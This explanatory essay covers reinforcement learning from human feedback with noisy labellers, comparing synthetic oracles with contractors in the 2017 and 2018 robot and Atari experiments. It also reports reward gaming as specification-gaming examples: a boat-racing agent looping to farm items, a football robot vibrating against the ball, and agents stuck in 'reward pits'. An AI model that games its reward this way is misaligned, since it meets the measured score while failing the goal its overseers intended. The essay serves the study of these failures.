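# Learning from human feedback with noisy non-expert labellers: synthetic oracles compared with real people

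## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and how labels go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent or a language model on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is now usually a neural network. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into words.

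Ordinary reinforcement learning needs somebody to write the reward as a program. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most goals do not come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear how to construct one. Simple substitutes tend to produce unintended behaviour. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

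Demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task, which rules out, for example, controlling a many-jointed robot whose body is very different from a human's. Judging is easier, and Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A preference label is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better or that they tie, and a labeller is whoever gives it. Most human labellers are non-experts, with no training in machine learning or in the task they judge. In research, the labeller is often a program, and how well results obtained with it apply to people depends on how people's labels differ from the program's.

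### The training loop

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues made the method practical for deep neural networks. Later work largely keeps their loop, which runs as follows.

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the system records what it does.
2. The system takes pairs of segments from the recording, each a second or two long, and shows them to a labeller as video clips. The labeller picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
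3. The system fits a reward model to the labels. This is a network that takes in a behaviour and puts out a number, and fitting means adjusting it until the segments that labellers preferred get the higher totals.
4. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output in place of a written reward.
5. The changed policy behaves in new ways, the system draws new pairs from the new behaviour, and the labeller judges those.

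For a language model, the labeller compares two answers to the same prompt instead of two segments, and developers usually run the steps one after another rather than at the same time.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like the behaviour that labellers saw. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the policy will learn exactly the behaviour that the reward model scores inaccurately. The fifth step, collecting fresh labels, corrects the reward model for that behaviour, provided the labels are right.

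### From comparisons to a score

A preference label carries no number, and the policy needs one. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of segment A, and $R_B$ the same for B. The model takes the probability that a labeller prefers A to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

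Chess ratings work in much the same way. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, the system compares these probabilities with the labels by means of the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0 if the labeller chose A, the reverse if the labeller chose B, and both are one half for a tie. Training adjusts the network to lower the sum of the losses over all pairs.

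Suppose the reward model gives segment A a total of 4 and segment B a total of 3. The formula then gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training on a label for A moves the two totals further apart, while training on a label for B moves them closer together, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

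Lambert notes that only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 104 and 103 would give the same 73%. A reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount therefore does no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes more generally that the size of an error matters less than how it relates to the behaviours that training favours.

The formula also assumes that labellers make many mistakes on close calls and almost none on clear ones. This is not a very good model of human error, because real people make accidental mistakes on easy pairs too. With totals of 14 and 3, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 60,000 that a labeller picks the worse segment, so one accidental wrong label produces a loss of 11. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which raises the chance of a wrong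 label on that pair to about 5% and limits the loss to about 3.

### Why researchers put a program in the labeller's place

A synthetic oracle is a program that reads the true reward, the score that comes with a benchmark task and is hidden from the agent. It adds up this score over each segment and always picks the segment with the higher total.

A synthetic oracle avoids the cost of human preference data, which Lambert puts at around $500,000 for a smaller commercial contract. It also answers at once, so a researcher can try many versions of an algorithm and repeat each run several times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), who introduced *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning, consider this prohibitive with real people. An oracle also gives the same label to the same pair every time, so a difference between two runs cannot come from inconsistent labelling.

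The most important reason to use an oracle is probably that the true reward is known, whereas nobody can put a number on what a contractor really wants. Researchers can therefore measure how much true reward the finished policy earns. They usually report this as a normalised return, which is that reward divided by what a policy trained directly on the true reward earns. Chat has no built-in score, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The practice continues in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which uses a summed-reward oracle alongside a version with human-like errors.

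The oracle is unlike a human labeller. It uses everything that happens in a segment, including quantities that no video shows. It gives every frame the same weight and can distinguish two reward totals however small the difference. Its labels are consistent, contain no mistakes, and exactly follow the reward that the benchmark's designer wrote. Lee and colleagues call it unrealistic to evaluate only with this ideal teacher.

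### Four ways a label can differ from the oracle's

The simplest departure is random error, a wrong label whose direction is unrelated to what the labeller is judging. Casper and colleagues mention lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure as causes, and add that labellers paid per item have a reason to cut corners. Random errors weaken the measured preference without reversing it. If one label in ten flips by accident, a true preference of 73% shows up in the data as 68%, and the inferred gap between the two totals shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. More labels will make the estimate of this smaller gap more precise.

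Labels are often inconsistent, meaning that the same pair gets different labels from different labellers or from one labeller at different times. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects from 2020 to 2022 in which labellers agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of this inconsistency is random error. Lambert lists other sources in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, including preferences that drift, depend on how the question is framed, or run in a circle. If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can satisfy all three labels, and the reward model can do no better than give A, B and C the same score.

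Disagreement between people is even harder to treat as noise. Suppose 60% of labellers like short answers and 40% like long ones. Nobody has made a mistake, but the reward model learns to score short answers modestly higher, and a policy that simply maximises that score will give everyone short answers. Disagreement is also more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), so a flat error rate of 10% is a simplification.

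Bias is an error that goes in the same direction whenever a certain feature is present. In chat, for example, labellers may favour the longer answer whether or not it is better. *ABC-Align* (2026) contrasts bias with random error, using items that each have 20 features and a true reward that is a weighted sum of them. The noisy labeller uses the right weights but adds a random number, zero on average, to every comparison, while the biased labeller uses the wrong weights and adds no noise. A researcher can recover the right weights with enough labels from the noisy labeller, but more labels from the biased one only give a more precise estimate of the wrong weights.

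Labels can be biased even when the labeller has no prejudice. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which a labeller always values behaviour A at 1. The same labeller values behaviour B at 10 in 40% of comparisons, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and scores it 0. B has the higher average value, 4 against 1, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, and collecting more of them would not correct this.

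Checking whether labellers agree with each other does not reveal a bias they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stressful working conditions could produce one by making many labellers at once favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have not measured this effect, but their arithmetic applies to any shared bias. If a fifth of the labels come from affected labellers, and the bias raises their chance of choosing a validating answer by 15 percentage points, the overall share of validating choices rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift if the proportion from affected labellers stays the same.

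In the fourth case, the labeller makes no error but wants something other than what the benchmark rewards. For example, the standard simulated robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces in the robot's joints. A person watching a video cannot see torque and has no reason to care about it, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their tasks. This case and bias both appear in the labels as a steady preference for some feature, so telling them apart requires knowing from another source what the labeller was trying to achieve.

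A labeller whose aims differ from the benchmark's can even be useful, if they favour any sign of progress while the benchmark counts only success. Rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself is called reward shaping, and it gives the agent something to learn from before it first succeeds. Shaping can also lead the agent to pursue the steps and neglect the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of bonus that avoids this.

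### The same error rate, two different outcomes

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 labels comparing the behaviour of a simulated walking robot, and 100 of them are wrong. The labels cover ten kinds of comparison, with 100 pairs each. One kind compares walking upright with shuffling on the knees, and the true reward favours walking.

If the errors are scattered, each kind of pair has about 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones. The reward model then scores the better behaviour about 2.2 higher than the worse one in all ten kinds. If all 100 errors instead fall on the knee-shuffling pairs, the labels for the other nine kinds are all correct. Every label on the knee-shuffling pairs then favours shuffling, and nothing in the data contradicts them.

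An audit would show that the labels were 90% accurate in both cases. The resulting policies would be very different, because training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest. If shuffling now scores above everything else, the policy will shuffle all the time, even though only a tenth of the comparisons were labelled wrongly. Collecting ten times as many labels would not help, because there would be 1,000 labels in favour of shuffling and still none against it.

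Scattered errors slow learning, and where labels are few they can have the same effect as a bias. If only three labels bear on some behaviour and the error rate is 10%, there is nearly a 3% chance that most of them are wrong.

Over-optimisation is the point in training where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert explains that, unlike ordinary overfitting, it comes from optimising too hard for a proxy for the real goal.

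Random error alone should not make true reward fall as the learned score rises, at least in a simple model. Gao and colleagues consider a learned score equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Selecting for a high learned score then selects partly for noise, so true reward still rises, but more slowly than the learned score. If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each extra point of learned score brings 0.8 of a point of true reward on average. When true reward falls, either the noise doesn't follow a bell curve or the errors depend on the behaviour.

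Policy training can also enlarge a small bias. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, and in the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a bias grows more when this penalty is weaker. Their shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap between two answers. This raises the odds of the favoured answer by 13% if the penalty weight is 1, and more than triples them if the weight is 0.1.

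## Contractors against a synthetic oracle in robot and Atari tasks, 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method practical, and their experiments also compared labellers directly. They trained agents on labels from people, labels from a synthetic oracle, or the true reward, then scored every agent on the true reward. People's labels were nearly as useful as the oracle's on most tasks and more useful on two. This evidence is limited because each human result comes from a single training run.

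### Fifteen tasks

Eight of the tasks use simulated robots. Two involve balancing pendulums, one involves reaching for a dot with an arm, and five (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and the four-legged Ant) involve making a body travel. The other seven tasks are Atari games.

| | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Oracle labels per task | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 3,300 or 5,500, and probably a larger number |
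| Length of each clip | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Runs behind each human result | 1 | 1 |
| Runs behind each oracle result | 5 | 3 |

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, so 700 labels take between 35 minutes and an hour, and 5,500 take about five hours at 3 seconds each. In an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a run.

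The system trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and sent out for labelling those on which the models' predictions varied most. A quarter of the robot labels and the first 500 Atari labels covered the random behaviour of an untrained agent. After that, the labelling rate fell as training went on.

Christiano and colleagues also removed other ways for the agent to learn the goal. The standard robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling matters. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. They also blacked out the on-screen score in the games so that the reward model could not read it.

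The researchers chose the length of the clips to suit human labellers. Labellers needed a while to understand a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

### What the contractors were told

Contractors signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and judged one pair of clips after another. The general rule was to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events visible in the clip. They could also answer "tie" or "can't tell".

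The instructions for the robot tasks were close to a reward function written in words. For Hopper, the first priority was that the robot's centre should move to the right, and contractors compared the centre's height only when two clips were nearly tied. For the reaching arm, they were to rate staying at a middling distance from the target throughout the clip above being close for part of it and far away for the rest. An oracle needs no such guidance because it adds up the reward over all the frames. Without a written rule, each contractor might have combined the frames differently.

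Before judging a game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. They were then given a line or two about good and bad play. In BeamRider, for instance, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. They were to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. They were to treat a clip that began after the agent had died as average play, but one that showed the death as definitely bad.

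These contractors were non-experts with no background in the algorithm or the environments, but they were well briefed. Labellers without a written list of priorities would probably agree with the oracle less often.

### How close people came to the oracle

On all eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 oracle labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On every task except Ant, 700 labels from contractors were about as useful as 350 to 700 from the oracle, depending on the task. On Ant, the contractors' labels worked better than the oracle's.

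Agents trained on 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than agents given the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because a reward model gives positive scores to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. *Learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction of the method, reports a similar effect in Pong, where a reward model trained on oracle labels seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game awards nothing for that. Some reward shaping therefore occurs without human involvement, so when a human-trained agent outperforms one trained on the true reward, that does not by itself show that people understood the task better than the person who wrote the reward.

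The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 oracle labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, training on oracle labels got near that level but more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout it never did. In most games, human labels performed about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels.

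The number of oracle labels behind that last figure has to be inferred. The paragraph that introduces the Atari results lists 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels, which are the numbers from the robot tasks and look like a copying mistake. The discussion that follows refers to 3,300, which is 40% less than 5,500. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), lists approximate 2017 scores for 3,300 and 5,500 labels. These must be oracle results, because the Enduro score is zero and the contractors' Enduro agent did well.

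| Game | Score with 3,300 oracle labels | Score with 5,500 oracle labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 |

(The 2017 paper also mentions a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", which suggests at least one run with more than 5,500.)

These scores weaken the 40% figure. In four of the six games the oracle did equally well with 3,300 or 5,500 labels, so contractors who matched it at one number also matched it at the other. The agents may have learned at different speeds, but we can't tell from their final scores in these games how useful a human label was compared with a synthetic one. Only Qbert and Seaquest allow that comparison, and in Qbert the agent trained on the contractors' labels failed.

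### Ant, Enduro and Qbert

In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to move to the right. Contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot was standing upright or, failing that, the one in which its centre was higher. They were to consider speed to the right only to break ties. This ranking was useful reward shaping, and the human-trained agent clearly outperformed the oracle-trained ones. The benchmark's own reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

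The contractors' advantage over the oracle on Ant came largely from their instructions, which gave them a different objective from the oracle's. A program could have followed the same instructions. Testing an oracle that ranked clips by posture first and speed second would have separated the effect of the rule from that of human judgement.

Enduro is a driving game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent that starts with random actions hardly ever overtakes any, so A3C, the learning algorithm used for the games, made little headway even with the true reward. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from. The instructions may also have helped, since they told contractors that being passed was bad, and this distinguishes a slow car from a stationary one long before the agent overtakes anything. *Learning through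 human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, describes the eventual result as superhuman.

The agent trained on the oracle's labels scored zero in Enduro more because of A3C than because of the labels. When Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN, a different learning algorithm, oracle labels produced scores of 1,400 to 1,600. They also changed other parts of the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, but it suggests that the contractors' shaping made up for poor exploration and that a better learner would have needed it less.

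In Qbert, human labels worked less well than oracle labels. The player hops around a stack of blocks to change their colour, and the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short Qbert clips might be confusing and hard to evaluate. Ibarz and colleagues later found support for this. Over short stretches, a reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish, for example, between an agent that had coloured one block and an agent that had coloured two, while a model trained on oracle labels did.

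Qbert is also the game in which extra labels from the oracle helped most, raising the score from 5,000 points to 13,000. If people's answers contain less information per clip than the oracle's, the loss should lower scores most in this game. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), concedes that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. Five minutes of play may not have been enough for the contractors to develop that intuition.

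### How far the comparison can be trusted

The biggest weakness is that each task had only one run with human feedback. Reinforcement learning gives different results each time, even with identical settings, because the network's starting values and the agent's early actions are random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) demonstrates this on a version of the Cheetah task with TRPO, the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used for the robots. Ten runs that differed only in their random seed were split into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Since averages of five runs can differ that much by chance, comparing one human-feedback run with an average of five synthetic-oracle runs gives only weak evidence about any particular task.

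The reproduction ran into the same problem. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes settings that seemed to work on the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, but succeeded in only one of three repeat runs.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the results on individual tasks. Chance could easily make human labels look half as efficient as the oracle's on one task and equally efficient on another, and it could have exaggerated their advantage in Ant. It is less likely to explain why human labels performed as well as the oracle's, or slightly worse, on most of the fifteen tasks.

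One of the authors, rather than a contractor, labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, which leaves six robot tasks with non-expert labels. The authors also labelled the three new behaviours that the paper is best known for: a backflip (900 labels, under an hour), running on one leg (800 labels) and keeping level with other cars in Enduro (about 1,300 labels). The backflip is therefore evidence about what an expert can teach, although DeepMind's announcement mentions it in the same sentence as feedback "from a non-expert".

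No contractor could have applied the torque penalties, so removing them made the comparison more favourable to people. That was reasonable if the aim was to test whether people can convey a goal they share with the benchmark, but it means the robot results cannot show how much is lost when the goals differ.

Christiano and colleagues tested the design of their method by removing or changing six components in turn, using labels from the oracle rather than from people. In one test, they replaced comparisons with numerical scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither was consistently better on Atari. The main reason for using comparisons was that people give them more consistently than scores, but this test could not check that because an oracle is perfectly consistent at both.

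Later work filled some of these gaps. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) note in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that the 2017 comparison did not explain why results depended on the task. They reused its walking instructions in a larger study with crowd workers.

### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

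The labour figure is somewhat low. It allows 3.6 seconds per label, with no breaks and no time for learning the game. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, the work would take nearly seven hours and cost $48. On the original estimate, three human runs for each of the seven games, to match the oracle's three, would have cost only about $760 in wages, so wages alone don't explain why each game had only one human run. Organising the contractors was probably harder, as they had to be available while the agent trained.

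### The allowance for random answers

The system made one explicit concession to human error, the assumption that a labeller has a 10% chance of answering at random. The 2017 paper describes it only in words. Ibarz and colleagues give the formula that they used:

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

Here $\hat P$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that the labeller prefers a given segment. In effect, the labeller follows that probability 90% of the time and chooses at random the other 10%. Half of those random choices favour the segment, which gives the 0.05. When a label contradicts a gap of 10 points, this allowance for random choices raises the label's probability from 0.000045 to just over 0.05 and reduces the loss from 10 to 3.

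The effect on training is greater than the drop from 10 to 3 suggests, because a network learns from the slope of the loss. The slope is how quickly the loss would fall if the gap between the two scores narrowed.

| Gap that the label contradicts | Loss, plain | Loss, with allowance | Slope, plain | Slope, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
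| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Under the plain formula, the more a label contradicts the model's prediction, the more it changes the model. With the allowance for error, a label that contradicts a large predicted gap is assumed to be an accident and has almost no effect. This is useful when the labeller's finger slipped, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix the model when it is confidently wrong.

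For purely random errors at the assumed rate, the allowance gives the right answer on average. For example, a true gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. If 5% of labels flip by accident, the observed preference falls to 71%. The plain formula then gives a gap of 0.89, while the corrected one gives 1. Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their own human experiments. At 10%, the corrected formula gives a gap of only 0.87.

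The fixed allowance for random error slightly worsens the effect of biased labels. If 90% of the labels on some kind of pair favour the worse behaviour, the plain formula gives that behaviour a lead of 2.2. The corrected formula gives it a lead of 2.8, because it treats half of the 10% of labels that disagree as accidental. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most earlier work on noisy labels assumed, as the fixed allowance does, that errors are spread evenly and unrelated to what the labeller sees.

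Nobody showed in 2017 that the allowance for labelling errors helped. Christiano and colleagues did not include it among the six components they tested, and tests with an oracle that never errs could not have shown its value. The programmer who reproduced the work left it out, not seeing how to implement it so that it would affect training, and still used human labels to teach an agent to keep level with other cars in Enduro. Lee and colleagues later tried a correction with the same two numbers and found marginal gains, but they applied it to the label instead of the prediction. With their version, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 10 still produces a loss of 9.5, so their result is weak evidence about the 2017 formula.

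### Why human labels fell short

Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons why human labels did slightly worse than the oracle's on Atari: contractors made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run disagreed, and they labelled at an uneven rate. The published results cannot show how much each contributed, because all three were present in every contractor-labelled run and the researchers did not vary any of them separately.

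In theory, mistakes alone could explain the reported shortfall. By the standard measure from information theory, an either-or answer carries one bit of information if it is always right, 0.71 bits if it is wrong 5% of the time, and 0.53 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time. At the mistake rates measured in 2018, a human label would carry between half and three-quarters as much information as an oracle label, which roughly matches the shortfall. Christiano and colleagues could have checked the rate in their own data by comparing each contractor's answer with the true reward, but they published no such figure. That comparison would also have counted differences of interpretation as mistakes.

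Disagreement between contractors is even harder to isolate, because measuring it requires several people to judge the same pairs, and the 2017 paper reports no agreement rates.

The uneven labelling rate is the only one of the three that had a visible effect. In the Hopper task, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. The agent keeps training when nobody is labelling, so a contractor who works in bursts gives many labels on one version of its behaviour and none on the versions that follow. In the Atari games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so a long burst also pushed out older and more varied ones.

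Badly timed labels can harm training even when every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents only on oracle labels collected at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long rallies. Contractors' labels were spread far more evenly, but the experiment makes timing a credible cause of their weaker results. Better scheduling could fix that problem without any improvement in people's judgement.

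The list omits two other possible causes. A second or two of video may not show enough, as in Qbert, and the differences could be due to chance, given the single runs. To tell the causes apart, researchers would have to change one at a time, for instance by having an oracle label clips on the contractors' timetable or choose the wrong clip at a known rate.

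## Label mistakes and well-meant shaping in nine Atari games, 2018

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI made an oracle choose the wrong clip at a known rate and compared the results with those from contractors' labels. The 2017 experiments had not included this test. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and random mistakes at that rate did little harm in most of the nine games. In Breakout and Pong, the bigger problem was that contractors rewarded something other than the game's score.

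### Demonstrations, then labels

The agents learned from demonstrations as well as preference labels. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on a reward model in the usual loop. Six of the games came from the 2017 set. The other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are very hard for an agent to explore without demonstrations.

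A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them on the policy's initial behaviour and the rest at a falling rate over 50 million steps. These labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. Shorter schedules used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. The oracle gave most of the labels, but in one setup contractors with no background in reinforcement learning replaced it on the full and half schedules.

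The oracle labelled new clips after every round of 100,000 steps. The contractors labelled about every six hours, and the policy trained for about 12 rounds in between. At that pace, a full run of 500 rounds takes more than ten days. This may be why each human condition had only one run, while each oracle condition had three.

As in 2017, the researchers hid the score and the end of each episode from the agent. In every game except Pong, the oracle instead applied a penalty at the end of an episode, so its labels did not follow the score exactly.

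### Where people did better and worse

Beamrider was the only game in which contractors' labels produced a better agent than the oracle's. Their labels produced clearly worse agents in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar ones in the other five games. Ibarz and colleagues think the contractors were probably shaping the reward in Beamrider without meaning to, but do not identify what the contractors favoured.

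With one human run per condition, some of these differences could be luck. Breakout scores varied widely even between oracle runs, depending on whether the agent learned to send the ball behind the wall of bricks. Luck is less likely to explain the Pong result, because agents trained on oracle labels solved that game in every setup, even with few labels. The researchers also found evidence beyond the scores by examining the reward models themselves.

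### Four possible causes of a bad agent

An agent trained on a learned reward may score badly for any of four reasons, two of which can occur even with perfect labels.

| Cause | Possible with an oracle? | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model does not fit the labels | Yes | Learned reward does not track true reward, even with oracle labels |
| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | Yes | Learned reward tracks true reward, but the agent still scores badly |
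| The labeller makes mistakes | No | An oracle that errs at the same rate does similar damage |
| The labeller wants something other than the game's score | No | Human-trained rewards are further off than mistakes can explain |

Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward models by cutting a trained agent's play into stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotting the learned reward for each stretch against the true reward. With a perfect reward model, every point would fall on one straight line.

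Models trained on oracle labels came reasonably close to the true reward in most games, especially over longer stretches, so a poor fit was not the general problem. Models trained on contractors' labels also did well in Enduro. They had trouble with short stretches of Qbert and Hero but tracked the true reward over 1,000 steps in both games. They failed in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the three games in which the contractors' agents did worst.

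The training loss alone would have been misleading. In Enduro, the agent played well even though the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, the worst of any game. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle still picks a winner. The reward model ignored most of these tiny differences and learned the important events, such as crashes.

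An oracle can also teach the wrong goal. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface regularly. The agents never learned to do this, because the penalty for ending the game was smaller than what they gained by staying down and shooting. They scored about 500, while the same learning algorithm reached 12,400 when it had the advantage of seeing the true reward at every step. Preference labels made the problem worse because they don't show how much more a rescue is worth than a kill. Comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

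### Making the oracle err

To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers kept the contractors' setup but had the oracle do the labelling again, and made some of its labels wrong. This changed the error rate while keeping the aim of the labelling the same. At the contractors' error rate of 5% to 10%, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

Mistakes therefore explain part of the contractors' poor result in Montezuma's Revenge but probably little of it in Breakout and Pong, where the more likely cause is that the contractors had a different aim. In Pong, however, the agent improved substantially when contractors supplied 6,800 labels instead of 3,400, which would not happen if their labels simply taught the wrong goal. There was only one run at each number of labels, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this.

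The experiment has other limits. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they counted the contractors' mistakes, and a count based on the game's score would include deliberate choices as mistakes. The altered oracle kept labelling after every round, so the experiment did not test the effect of six-hour gaps in labelling. The training also included the fixed allowance for random answers, and a system without it might have coped less well with mistakes.

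Montezuma's Revenge is sensitive to label mistakes because its rewards are sparse. The player earns no points until they cross a room full of hazards and reach a key, so most clips contain no reward and the right label for most pairs is a tie.

Suppose that one clip in 50 contains a reward. Of 6,800 random pairs, about 267 then have a reward in exactly one clip, and about 6,530 have none in either. If the labeller errs on 5% of pairs, and a mistake on a tied pair means picking one of the clips, the data will contain about 327 arbitrary preferences and about 253 that correctly identify a reward. In a game where one clip is better in nearly every pair, the same error rate would leave about 6,460 correct preferences and 340 wrong ones.

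Few labels cover any one situation in Montezuma's Revenge, so labelling mistakes don't average out, and the reward model can easily assign a small reward to an arbitrary spot. If that spot is near the start, the agent can reach it far more often than it can reach the key.

### Three ways that helpful labels misled the agent

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor tried to help by penalizing deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. Suppose reaching the key is worth 1, and each attempt succeeds one time in 20 and otherwise ends in death. Without a penalty, an attempt is worth 0.05 on average and standing still is worth 0. A penalty of only 0.1 per death lowers the average value of an attempt to −0.045, so standing still becomes the better choice. The agent then stops producing clips in which it reaches the key, so the contractor can't reward any.

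The contractors may have been following instructions. Ibarz and colleagues instructed them the same way as in 2017, when contractors were told in writing that a clip showing a death was definitely bad. The oracle's own penalty applied only at the end of a game, after the last life.

In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. This seems a sensible way to teach a beginner, because a player who can't hit the ball can't score. But after a miss, the game restarts with a new ball that is easy to hit, so a player could sometimes gain by missing on purpose. The contractors may never have noticed the connection, because a clip of the easy hit looks good if it leaves out the deliberate miss before it.

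The third kind of failure arose when contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. This was probably because the reward model received only the last four frames, so it could not distinguish new places from ones the agent had already visited. It could only learn to reward certain screens, and the agent could return to those screens indefinitely.

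Experts make the same mistake. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a collection of cases in which agents met an objective as written but not as intended, includes a football robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible.

### When shaping helps

People seem to intend this kind of feedback as a comment on what the learner just did, but an agent treats it as reward to maximise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 crowd workers to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. The workers rated individual steps on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave ratings that would let a dog gain reward by walking up the path, cutting back through the garden and starting again. With each step scored from −1 to +1,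 the total for this six-step loop averaged 1.20. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over several days, and 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total.

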